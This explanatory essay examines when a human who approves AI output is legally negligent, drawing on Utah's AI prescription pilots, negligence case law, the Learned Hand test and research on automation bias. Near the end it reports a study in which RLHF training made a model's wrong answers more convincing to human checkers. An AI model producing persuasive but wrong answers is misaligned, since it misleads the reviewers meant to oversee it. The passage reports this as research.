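# When a human reviewer of AI output should be judged negligent

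## What does negligence mean for someone who approves an AI's output?

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes a person who carelessly injures someone else pay for the injury. Many organisations now use AI systems only if a person, the reviewer, checks or approves the output. When the reviewer lets a wrong output through and it hurts somebody, a court will usually apply the law of negligence to decide whether the reviewer did wrong. The organisation that uses the system and sets the reviewer's task, time and tools is the deployer, and the company that builds the system is the developer.

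In October 2025 the state of Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, test an AI system that renews prescriptions. In the pilot's first phase, a licensed physician has to authorise every renewal. Suppose the system recommends renewing naproxen, a common painkiller, for a patient who has since started on apixaban, a blood thinner. Together the two drugs raise the risk of serious bleeding. The apixaban is on the medication list in front of the physician, but the last sixty recommendations were all sensible, and she approves this one too. The patient is hospitalised with a stomach bleed. This example is invented, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state about three months after the launch.

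To win damages from the physician, the patient must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that he suffered actual damage. The law firm Stevens & Bolton gives essentially the same list for AI cases in England, in its summary of a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body.

Duty and damage are easy to establish here, because a physician who authorises a prescription owes the patient care and a stomach bleed is damage. Causation is also easier to establish against a reviewer who can reject an output than against a developer, because the reviewer is much closer to the injury. Had the physician refused, the pharmacy would not have dispensed the drug. Elizabeth Och, a litigator, thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs in AI cases, because models are opaque and several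 people often stand between the output and the harm (Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*). Those difficulties mostly affect claims against developers. The remaining question is breach, which depends on whether a careful physician would have refused.

### The reasonable person

Breach means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. A bad outcome does not prove it. In Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks (1856), one of the cases in CALI's *Negligence*, a textbook chapter, a fire plug that had worked for 25 years gave way in the extreme frost of 1855 and flooded a house. The court found no negligence, because the company had prepared for the frosts that experience would lead a prudent person to expect. (Judge Learned Hand later put the comparison into algebra, weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent.)

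Good faith is no defence either. The classic authority is Vaughan v. Menlove, an English case of 1837 in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's two cottages. Badly stacked hay can heat up and ignite by itself, and people repeatedly warned him of the danger over five weeks. His stock was insured, and he said he would chance it. He did make a kind of chimney through the stack, but the hay still caught fire, possibly because of the chimney. The fire spread through his barn and stables and destroyed the cottages.

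Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not be liable for being less intelligent than others. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument. He said that liability based on each person's judgment would be as variable as "the length of the foot of each individual", and that juries should hold everyone to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. So a reviewer is not excused by her sincere trust in the AI or by a lifelong habit of skimming.

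The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this rule, which holds everyone to the same standard of care, in 1881 on the ground that a clumsy man's slips trouble his neighbours as much as guilty ones. He made an exception for a distinct defect, such as blindness, that everyone can recognise and that makes a precaution impossible. Pennsylvania's highest court later considered what care a blind person must still take. In Smith v. Sneller (1942), a nearly blind salesman who fell into a trench in the pavement recovered nothing because he had gone out without a cane, a dog or a companion. Later, in Davis v. Feinstein, a blind man who had been using his cane when he fell into an open cellarway kept the verdict in his favour. Much of the disagreement about reviewers' liability is over whether a reviewer whose attention fades after hours of screening is more like Menlove, whose poor judgment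 did not excuse him, or the blind man with the cane.

Courts compare a professional with competent members of the same profession. Under England's Bolam test, which comes from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The test still applies when the doctor uses AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). But accepted practices for reviewing AI output have hardly had time to form. Och expects American courts to piece the standard together from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony.

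Early figures from Doctronic's pilot give some idea of how often competent reviewers disagree. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended over the first five months. In the remaining cases, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the renewal. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, so a colleague would have signed about six of every nine renewals that one doctor queried. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, but with this much disagreement it is hard to infer carelessness just because another doctor would have hesitated. The naproxen case is harder to excuse, since the conflicting drug was on the screen.

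### Three kinds of reviewer

What a reasonable reviewer would have done also depends on what the job allows. That varies between reviewing jobs, and a second Utah pilot, which began in October 2026, covers most of the range. In that pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels.

An AI's output takes effect only after an approving reviewer has seen it and agreed to it. For example, two physicians must independently approve every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). The typical danger in this role is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output, or the lack of one, over contrary evidence.

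A monitoring reviewer watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when it goes wrong. The standard example is the driver of a partially automated car, who must watch the road and be ready to take over while the system steers and controls speed. The danger is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events as a monitoring task goes on. In Nolla's next stage, for up to 500 patients, a physician will do a slower version of this job. The AI will issue prescriptions directly, and the physician will review every case afterwards, at least weekly. She can stop a treatment, but she may be too late to prevent the first dose.

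An escalation reviewer handles only the cases that the system, or another person, flags. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use this kind of review with software that looks for guns. Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution* (2025) describes a case in which the software mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a weapon. The district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the school's principal didn't know that and asked the school's police officer to step in. The student was handcuffed. The reviewers had made the right decision, and the failure was in communicating it. However, they could only have corrected a false alarm, because if the software had missed a real gun, they would have had no alert to review.

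In the last stage of the Nolla pilot, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions, along with every reported side effect, so as many as nine in ten prescriptions may go out without any physician having looked at them. Each one still carries the licence of a named physician, the "prescriber of record", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It makes little sense to accuse that physician of carelessly reviewing a prescription she never saw. A patient would have to find an earlier fault, perhaps that the physician agreed to be the named prescriber for a system without finding out how well it worked.

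### Who pays

A negligent reviewer is personally liable, but she often doesn't pay the damages herself. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. The rule does not normally cover independent contractors, so it can matter a good deal whether the reviewer is an employee or a contractor.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK taskforce took the view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's mistakes, because the system is not a legal person, but that an employer can still be vicariously liable for a person's negligent misuse of AI. To hold the deployer vicariously liable, an injured person therefore needs a human who was at fault, and the reviewer who clicked "approve" is the easiest to find. This gives the injured person a reason to accuse the reviewer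 even when the reviewer has no money. Madeleine Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone".

A claimant can sue the deployer for its own carelessness, for instance in choosing a bad system, without showing that the reviewer was careless. English law also recognises some "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, the taskforce thinks a body with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that its AI causes, even if it was not negligent in using the AI. So for a patient in an English hospital, it may not matter much whether the reviewer was careless.

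Often several parties are at fault. Most American states apply comparative fault, under which the jury divides responsibility by percentage. In Lifson v. City of Syracuse, a case in the CALI chapter, a driver killed a pedestrian and said sun glare had blinded him. The jury found the city and the victim at fault and cleared the driver. New York's highest court reversed in 2011 because the trial judge should not have told the jury to consider whether the glare was a sudden emergency.

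Suppose, using invented figures, that the patient in the naproxen case loses $300,000, and a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the physician, 50% to the company for its own carelessness as deployer, 20% to a separate developer, and 10% to the patient for not mentioning his new medicine. The physician owes $60,000, the company $150,000, and the developer $60,000, and the patient bears the remaining $30,000. If the physician is an employee, the company is vicariously liable for her share too, which brings its total to $210,000. In some states the patient could collect the full $270,000 from any one defendant, who would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

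The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI shares that responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Utah requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance or self-insure, so someone should at least be able to pay patients' claims.

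### Other kinds of fault

This section concerns ordinary civil negligence, which a claimant has to prove only on the balance of probabilities. The same mistake can lead to other proceedings with different tests.

Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care. Courts define it differently, and some require a conscious disregard of the danger. In civil cases, a finding of gross negligence can allow punitive damages or defeat a contract term that excludes liability. Courts used the phrase loosely in older cases. For example, the trial judge in Vaughan asked the jury about "gross negligence" and then described ordinary prudence.

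A prosecutor must prove criminal negligence beyond reasonable doubt. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template, the defendant must have failed to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that failure must be a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have noticed. Someone who noticed the risk and went ahead anyway was reckless, which is more serious. A momentary slip that is enough for civil liability will often fall well short of a crime.

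Professional discipline is different again, because a licensing body decides whether someone is fit to practise and can act even if nobody was hurt. Utah's arrangement with Doctronic separates discipline from civil liability. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not discipline a clinician whose only reliance on the AI is as the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient keeps every legal remedy, so the clinician could still be sued over the prescription. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls the licensing standards for clinicians "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline. That promise seems not to cover the physician in the naproxen case, who did more than serve as the named prescriber.

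### Why the question matters now

Utah's regulators treat physician approval as the safe fallback. In the acne pilot, every prescription returns to physician review after a critical system failure or a severe adverse event. Utah doctors disagree about how much human judgment a routine renewal needs. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that each refill calls for a fresh clinical assessment.

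Nolla can move to lighter oversight only with the state's written approval, after the AI and the physicians reach 95% agreement with no serious adverse events. The agreement rate doesn't measure the share of the AI's wrong outputs that physicians notice and stop. An error they overlook counts as agreement, so an AI whose mistakes go unnoticed could score as well as one that makes none. The adverse-event condition is a partial safeguard, but serious injuries would be rare among a hundred people using acne creams even if the prescribing were poor.

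## How does the Learned Hand test apply to a decision to approve?

The test is named after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal in the Second Circuit about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug, the *Carroll*, readjusted her mooring lines badly before the tug moved a barge from the next pier. The six barges broke loose and drifted together until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. She sank soon afterwards.

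Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon, twenty-one hours earlier. He later made up a story to explain his absence. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners Company, had been careless in leaving it unattended and should bear part of the loss.

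Earlier decisions about absent bargees pointed both ways, and Hand thought no general rule could fit them all, because the danger varied so much with place and time. The owner's duty, he wrote, depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger rose when a storm threatened, or in a crowded harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. But he also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that the bargee had to go ashore at times. The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. It left open whether anyone had to be there at night. Conners recovered only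 two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

Like a monitoring reviewer, the bargee had little to do most of the time and was there for the rare emergency. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, points out that Hand, oddly, was judging the owner's care but described the burden as the bargee's confinement. With AI, it is similarly unclear whose burden counts. An hour of careful checking burdens both the reviewer who does it and the deployer who pays for it, and the deployer has options that the reviewer lacks, such as hiring a second person.

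### Extra care and the harm it prevents

Hand's formula compares the total cost of a precaution with the total expected harm it would prevent, which can mislead when several levels of care are available. In one of Perry's examples, an activity creates an expected loss of $200. A $20 precaution would cut that loss to $50, and a $100 precaution would eliminate it. Because $100 is less than $200, the formula seems to require the $100 precaution. But choosing it over the $20 precaution costs another $80 and prevents only another $50 of expected harm. Economists therefore apply the test at the margin, so a person owes more care until the next step would cost more than the additional harm it prevents.

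For a reviewer, the probability of harm has two parts, because the AI has to be wrong and the reviewer has to miss it. Checking more carefully changes only the second. She owes the more careful check if:

extra cost of the check < AI error rate × gain in catch rate × loss

The gain in catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the careful check would stop and the quicker one would not.

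In an invented example, a glance costs $1 of the reviewer's time and catches 40% of errors, while a careful check costs $10 and catches 80%. The AI gets 2% of its outputs wrong, and each error that gets through causes a $50,000 loss. The expected loss per output is then $600 after a glance (0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000) and $200 after a careful check (0.02 × 0.2 × $50,000). The careful check prevents $400 of expected harm for an extra $9, so a reviewer who only glances is plainly negligent.

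The careful check stops being worth the money when the AI error rate falls below 0.045%, or about one output in 2,200, because at that rate it prevents exactly $9 of harm. If fatigue cuts the careful check's catch rate to 50% while a glance still catches 40% of errors, the same $9 buys a gain of only ten percentage points, and the threshold rises to 0.18%.

| AI error rate | Harm prevented per output if the reviewer is rested | Harm prevented per output if she is tired | Worth an extra $9? |
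|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $400 | $100 | Yes, in both cases |
| 0.1% | $20 | $5 | Only if she is rested |
| 0.01% | $2 | $0.50 | No |

The middle row, with an error rate of 0.1%, gives an awkward result. A rested reviewer who merely glances is negligent and an exhausted one is not, because the exhausted reviewer's best effort would achieve so little. The answer changes if rest also counts as a precaution. If regular breaks cost $2 per output and restore the careful check's catch rate to 80%, breaks and careful checking together cost $12 and leave $10 of expected harm, a total of $22. A tired glance costs $1 and leaves $30, a total of $31. Either the reviewer or the deployer therefore has a duty to ensure the breaks happen, depending on who controls the schedule.

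### The cost of rejecting good outputs

Careful reviewers also stop some outputs that were right. A physician who wrongly refuses to renew a blood pressure drug may leave the patient without it for a week. That harm belongs on the cost side, so the extra cost of a careful check becomes:

extra cost of the check + (1 − AI error rate) × extra share of good outputs rejected × cost of a wrong rejection

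Suppose the careful check rejects 3% of good outputs, a glance rejects 1%, and each wrong rejection costs $500. At a 2% AI error rate, the additional wrong rejections add $9.80 per output, so the careful check costs $18.80 more than a glance. It is still worthwhile because it prevents $400 of harm, but the AI error rate above which it is worthwhile roughly doubles to 0.095%. If a wrong rejection instead costs $20,000, perhaps because it holds up urgent treatment, the careful check costs an extra $401 at the same 2% error rate, which is more than the harm it prevents.

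A reviewer may have trouble persuading a court to count these costs. Perry finds that most courts weigh only the burden on the defendant. One exception is Cooley v. Public Service Co., a 1940 New Hampshire case. A power cable fell on a telephone line in a storm, and the explosive noise injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the company should have installed wire-mesh baskets to keep the two lines apart. The court disagreed, because the baskets might have left live cables hanging over the street, where they could electrocute people.

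Perry thinks courts should count every foreseeable burden that a precaution puts on others. The case for this seems especially strong in medicine, where patients hurt by wrong refusals come from the same group that checking is meant to protect. Perry notes that these burdens should matter even to people who reject the economic view of negligence law and think it is about fairness between injurer and victim.

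### Better AI lowers the duty to check each item

If nothing else changes, a reviewer owes less care on each output as the AI improves. With the original figures, she owes a careful check when the error rate is above 0.045% and a glance when it is between 0.005% and 0.045%. Below 0.005%, or one wrong output in 20,000, even a $1 glance costs more than it saves.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model. An expert, such as a doctor, gets a recommendation from an AI that is either correct and based on sound information or no better than a coin toss. The expert can investigate which it is, at a cost, but the investigation may fail. Once the AI is accurate enough, society can do without the checking. In the model, it is then better to make the developer liable, which gives the developer a reason to improve accuracy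 further. But a better AI can also backfire, because experts may stop checking while checking is still worth its cost.

The threshold applies when the reviewer knows nothing specific about an output, but she usually knows something. Hand reasoned that a barge was in more danger when a storm was coming. In the naproxen case, the patient's blood thinner was listed on the screen. If half of the renewals for patients with a blood thinner on their list are wrong, a careful check costs $9 and prevents $10,000 of harm, however good the AI is on average. So a low error rate can excuse a reviewer for not searching for faults when nothing looks wrong, but not for ignoring a warning sign in front of her.

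Total harm can also be large when the duty on each item is small. A deployer might handle a million outputs a year with an AI error rate of 0.04%. Of the 400 wrong outputs, reviewers who only glance would let 240 through, and careful reviewers would let 80 through. Careful checking would prevent 160 injuries, worth $8 million, but it would cost an extra $9 million, so nobody has a duty to do it under the test.

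### Error rates that nobody knows

Hand himself had doubts about putting numbers into the formula. *On Determining Negligence* (Gilles, 2001) quotes Moisan v. Loftus (1949), where he wrote that the burden of care was the only factor anyone could ever estimate in figures, and often not even that. Probability might in theory be estimated from statistics, but he said these were never available.

The probability in the Hand test is easier to estimate for AI review than for barges, because one system produces thousands of comparable outputs and someone can recheck a sample. But confirming a very low error rate takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.045%, a deployer would need to recheck roughly 6,700 outputs and find no errors. Finding no errors in 100 outputs, the number of patients in the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, rules out only rates above about 3%.

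A court doesn't need the exact error rate. In the worked example, any rate above 0.045% gives the same answer, so showing that the rate might have been 1% or 5% doesn't help a reviewer who only glanced at the output. Uncertainty about the rate becomes a serious problem only near the threshold, where very good systems will tend to be.

The reviewer seldom has these figures, which the deployer or developer normally holds. She should be judged on the likelihood of error that she could have foreseen, including anything she ought to have asked about. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that English courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. Such an inference would help a patient suing a deployer that threw away its logs, but it would be unfair to draw one against a reviewer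 who never had access to them.

### Attention that leaves no trace

Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, distinguishes durable precautions, such as a handrail, from nondurable ones that a person has to repeat each time, such as checking a blind spot before changing lanes. A reviewer's attention is about as nondurable as a precaution can be. A court can often establish long afterwards whether a staircase had a handrail, but a computer log showing that a physician had the medication list open for eleven seconds can't show whether she read it.

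Rewarding reviewers for real effort is hard. De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule under which an expert escapes liability if she supervised the AI, and they warn that it could require a lot of information that courts can verify. Courts are likely to rely on substitutes, such as the time spent on each item. Reviewers who know this have a reason to keep each item open longer, whether or not they are reading it.

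### Hindsight

Whether someone was negligent depends on how the risk looked when she acted. Simons (1999), in *Negligence*, compares this to stopping a videotape at the moment of decision and asking what she should have done next. People find it difficult to ignore what happened afterwards. People, including doctors, rate the original risk of a medical technique much higher when they hear that it led to harm than when they hear nothing about the result. Simons adds that hiding the plaintiff's injury from a jury would be quite unrealistic.

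In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest, Htin argues that the problem is worse with AI. An engineer can usually work out why a bolt sheared, and so what a careful professional would have foreseen, but often not even the developer can explain why a neural network went wrong. Courts are then left to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

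Judging a single error at trial also distorts the test. If the AI's error rate was 0.01% and nothing marked out the bad output, the reviewer would have had to check 25,000 outputs carefully, at a cost of $225,000, to catch one more error. At trial, only the one wrong output is on the screen, so the comparison seems to be between a $9 check and a $50,000 loss.

In Adams v. Bullock (1919), one of Grady's cases, New York's highest court avoided this mistake. A twelve-year-old boy crossing a bridge was swinging an eight-foot wire when it touched an uninsulated trolley wire below, shocking and burning him. A jury found for him, but the court reversed. Guarding the wire at that bridge would have been easy, but Judge Cardozo wrote that no vigilance "unless fortified by the gift of prophecy" could have predicted where on the route such an accident would happen, so the company would have had to guard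 the whole line. A reviewer's lawyer could similarly argue that the reviewer would have had to scrutinize every output in the queue, provided that the bad one looked like the others.

### Outputs that no human can verify

Some AI systems are useful because they detect things that people cannot. Htin imagines a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from faint correlations between pixels that human eyes cannot see. A clinician cannot verify the result with her own senses. Htin writes that the burden of the precaution then "effectively approaches infinity", which either makes the negligence calculation void or, as some argue, means that the clinician is not negligent.

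Looking at the scan again takes the clinician ten minutes, so the burden is modest, and it seems wrong to treat it as infinite. A second look doesn't improve her catch rate, so it prevents no harm, and she doesn't owe one even if it takes almost no effort. The calculation still works, and it excuses her for failing to see what nobody could see.

When a precaution can't work, its benefit should be set to zero rather than its burden to infinity, because an infinite burden would wrongly excuse the reviewer from other precautions that may still work. Suppose a different kind of scan costs $400 and would reveal 70% of the AI's errors. At an AI error rate of 2% and a loss of $50,000, the scan prevents an expected $700 of harm, so a clinician who could have ordered it but didn't may well be negligent. She can also still catch ordinary mistakes, such as a result filed under the wrong patient's name.

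If the reviewer has no other way to check, the negligent decision may be someone else's choice to rely on her review. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, recognises that deciding to engage in an activity at all can be negligent. Perry explains that economists treat not engaging in the activity as an extreme precaution, whose burden is the benefit given up.

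The deployer's decision therefore depends on the alternatives. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of scans and the review catches nothing, so the expected loss is $1,000 per scan. If clinicians working without AI would be wrong on 3%, their expected loss is $1,500, and the hospital is right to use the AI even though the review is useless. If they would be wrong on only 1%, the AI adds $500 of expected loss per scan, and the hospital would have to save more than $500 per scan to justify using it.

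So in Htin's example, the reviewer isn't negligent in missing the tumour, and the hospital is at fault only if it had a better option. Such options include any safeguard that it skipped because it believed the review was working. Skipping a safeguard for that reason seems an easy mistake, since a hospital that trusts its clinicians to catch errors has little reason to pay for second scans. Htin's own remedy is to impose duties on deployers and developers.

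In the reverse case, a clinician sees no tumour and overrules an AI that correctly flagged one. Berz argues that an AI's better average record does not by itself oblige a doctor to defer to it, because the legal standard depends on what a human decision-maker can reasonably understand and act on. On this view, a clinician is not negligent merely because she wrongly accepted or rejected an output she could not verify.

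### How far courts use the test

American juries hardly ever hear about the Hand test. New York's standard instruction, which Grady quotes, defines negligence as failing to use the care "that a reasonably prudent person would have used under the same circumstances", and California's is similar. Carroll Towing was an admiralty case, which judges decide without a jury. Courts don't explain costs and benefits to jurors in ordinary negligence cases, although they know how to. A California instruction on defective product designs has jurors weigh the danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

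Judges use the test more than juries do, although scholars disagree about how much more. Perry cites courts in more than twenty states that have either referred to Hand's opinion or weighed the same factors without naming him. Section 3 of the Restatement lists as "primary factors" the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions, and an official comment calls this a cost-benefit test. Critics such as Richard Wright reply that courts rarely mention the formula outside Louisiana and the federal Seventh Circuit, which Perry considers an exaggeration. Gilles reports a wide gap between appeal courts, which typically explain negligence in terms of costs and benefits, and jury instructions, which typically leave the reasonable person undefined.

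Some of this disagreement is about what counts as using the test. In re City of New York (2008) arose from a Staten Island ferry crash in which the only pilot in the pilothouse lost awareness and many passengers were killed or injured. The court cited Hand's formula and used it to organise its inquiry. It thought keeping a second person near the pilothouse would have been a fairly small burden, since the ferry already carried two captains. But it found the burden and the expected harm hard to compare, and relied heavily on safety regulations in holding the city negligent.

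Courts don't usually apply the marginal version either. According to the Restatement's drafters, they let the plaintiff name a precaution the defendant could have taken and then compare it with what the defendant did. A patient suing a reviewer will naturally name an easy step that would have caught this particular error, such as opening the medication list.

Grady's account of how judges use the test is the most helpful one for reviewers. He argues that the test limits how much care a claimant can demand. Judges throw out claims and verdicts that demand more care than costs and benefits justify, as in Adams v. Bullock, but they generally let juries forgive a defendant who took less care than that. So a reviewer can use the test to defeat a claim that she should have run a check costing far more than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A patient who proves that a $9 check would have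 prevented $400 of expected harm has a good case, but the jury may still find for the reviewer.

English judges weigh similar factors, along with the social usefulness of the defendant's activity. Berz describes the result as "not a formula, but a framework for reasoned judgment".

### Putting a price on injury

Many people object to the test because it weighs money against injuries. The standard illustration is a story about the Ford Pinto that Simons calls mythical. In the story, Ford calculated that strengthening the fuel tanks of 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost $137.5 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. Ford valued preventing those harms at $49.5 million, so it did not strengthen them. In reality, a federal agency supplied the value of a life, the study covered all the cars sold in America in a typical year, and Ford did not rely on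 the figures when it decided against strengthening the tank. But the reasoning in the story is the same as that which allowed 160 avoidable injuries in the example of the million outputs.

One reply is that the objection is really to the prices used in the test. Gilles separates the facts in the test from the values people put on them. In his example, a surgeon could order $1,000 of tests to avoid a 1% chance that the patient will lose the use of a leg. Hand's formula doesn't determine whether the cost of the tests or the risk to the patient is greater. Gilles lists five approaches to that judgment, ranging from what people would pay to avoid the risk to a balance between one person's freedom of action and another's security. Anyone who thinks $50,000 is too low a value for the injury in the worked example can use $500,000 instead, and the threshold for a careful check drops to an error rate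 of 0.0045%.

Some people think it wrong to expose others to serious danger for one's own gain, even when prevention would cost more than the harm, and changing the price won't satisfy them. Perry accepts that the test is incompatible with this view of fairness. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib once defended the test as a way of giving other people's interests the same weight as one's own, but later changed his mind. Perry defends the test for its effects, because it gives people a reason to take precautions that are worth their cost and no reason to take wasteful ones.

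Simons would keep the Hand test's weighing but consider more than money or total welfare. He compares two drivers who speed. Amy is taking her child to hospital for what she reasonably believes is an emergency. Beatrice is hurrying to a business meeting, and reasonably believes that missing it would delay a new health system and might lead to several deaths. Amy seems justified in speeding and Beatrice does not, although Beatrice's trip may do more good.

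The same reasoning applies to a reviewer's motive for hurrying. One radiologist spends less time on each scan so that she can see ten more patients that day. Another hurries because the deployer pays her by the scan. The time saved could be worth the same amount in both cases, and they would then be equally careful under a purely monetary version of the test. Under Simons's version, we can judge the second more harshly because she put patients at risk for her own income, while the first was trying to get other patients seen.

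## Why do people miss errors they were asked to catch?

The worked examples assumed that a careful check catches 80% of errors. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG/CR-1278), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983, estimates how often a checker in a nuclear plant would miss another person's error.

| Type of check | Errors missed |
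|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Routine check with written materials | 10% |
| One-off check, with something to put the checker on alert | 5% |
| Check that involves taking a measurement | 1% |
| Routine check by a second checker | 50% |
| Check of equipment on which the checker's own safety depends | 0.1% |

Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgment, so the figures are rough. They expected a second checker to do much worse than the first, presumably because each person counts on the other. If the first misses 10% of errors and the second misses half of those, 5% get through. Two independent checks that each missed 10% would let through only 1%. The lowest figure suggests that people check better when they have a personal stake, although checking that the power is off before touching a cable is also fairly easy.

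### Trusting the machine

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target in a simulated cockpit while also watching several gauges and a map. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced when a gauge needed attention or the aircraft had reached a point on its route. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

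The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. The correct reading was on the screen, but students followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, so a reviewer who makes an error caused by automation may still be doing better than she would have without it.

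Students who felt that the aid was now responsible for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. Carelessness may not explain all of these errors. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce the same behaviour and better training doesn't address all of them. For example, one person follows a wrong instruction because she never looked at the gauge, while another looks at the gauge but believes the aid instead. The second case is closer to Menlove's poor judgment about his haystack.

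### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared.

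This vigilance decrement sets in too quickly to be ordinary tiredness, but tiredness makes the problem worse. *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) found that after 17 hours awake, people's hand-eye coordination was as poor as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries.

Even people who are not tired miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

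If the same thing happens with AI, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Fewer errors will still get through, but the number will fall more slowly than the AI's error rate. In Wolfe's experiment, making the tools ten times rarer cut the share of images with a missed tool only about fivefold, from 1.6% to 0.3%.

Time pressure probably also makes reviewers miss more errors. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for American aviation regulators, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) expected pilots to rely more on automation when short of time. They also thought pilots might hesitate to question a system if doing so made the flight less efficient. A reviewer with a long queue is in a similar position, because every objection puts her further behind.

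### Errors that are hard to verify

How often people catch an error also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves and planted errors in them. The workers caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When recognising an error required understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure, they caught only 31%, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

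The time a reviewer spends on each item would give a court only weak evidence of care. Beck and colleagues found that workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on items they judged correctly and on items they got wrong. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other differences, they found that slower workers were more accurate and caught more errors, but also rejected more good answers.

Fluent, confident writing can make errors even harder to see. AI companies often train models on human ratings, which reward answers that people find convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after such training. The training was not meant to make the model deceptive, and it did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24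 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

### Failing to notice and failing to object

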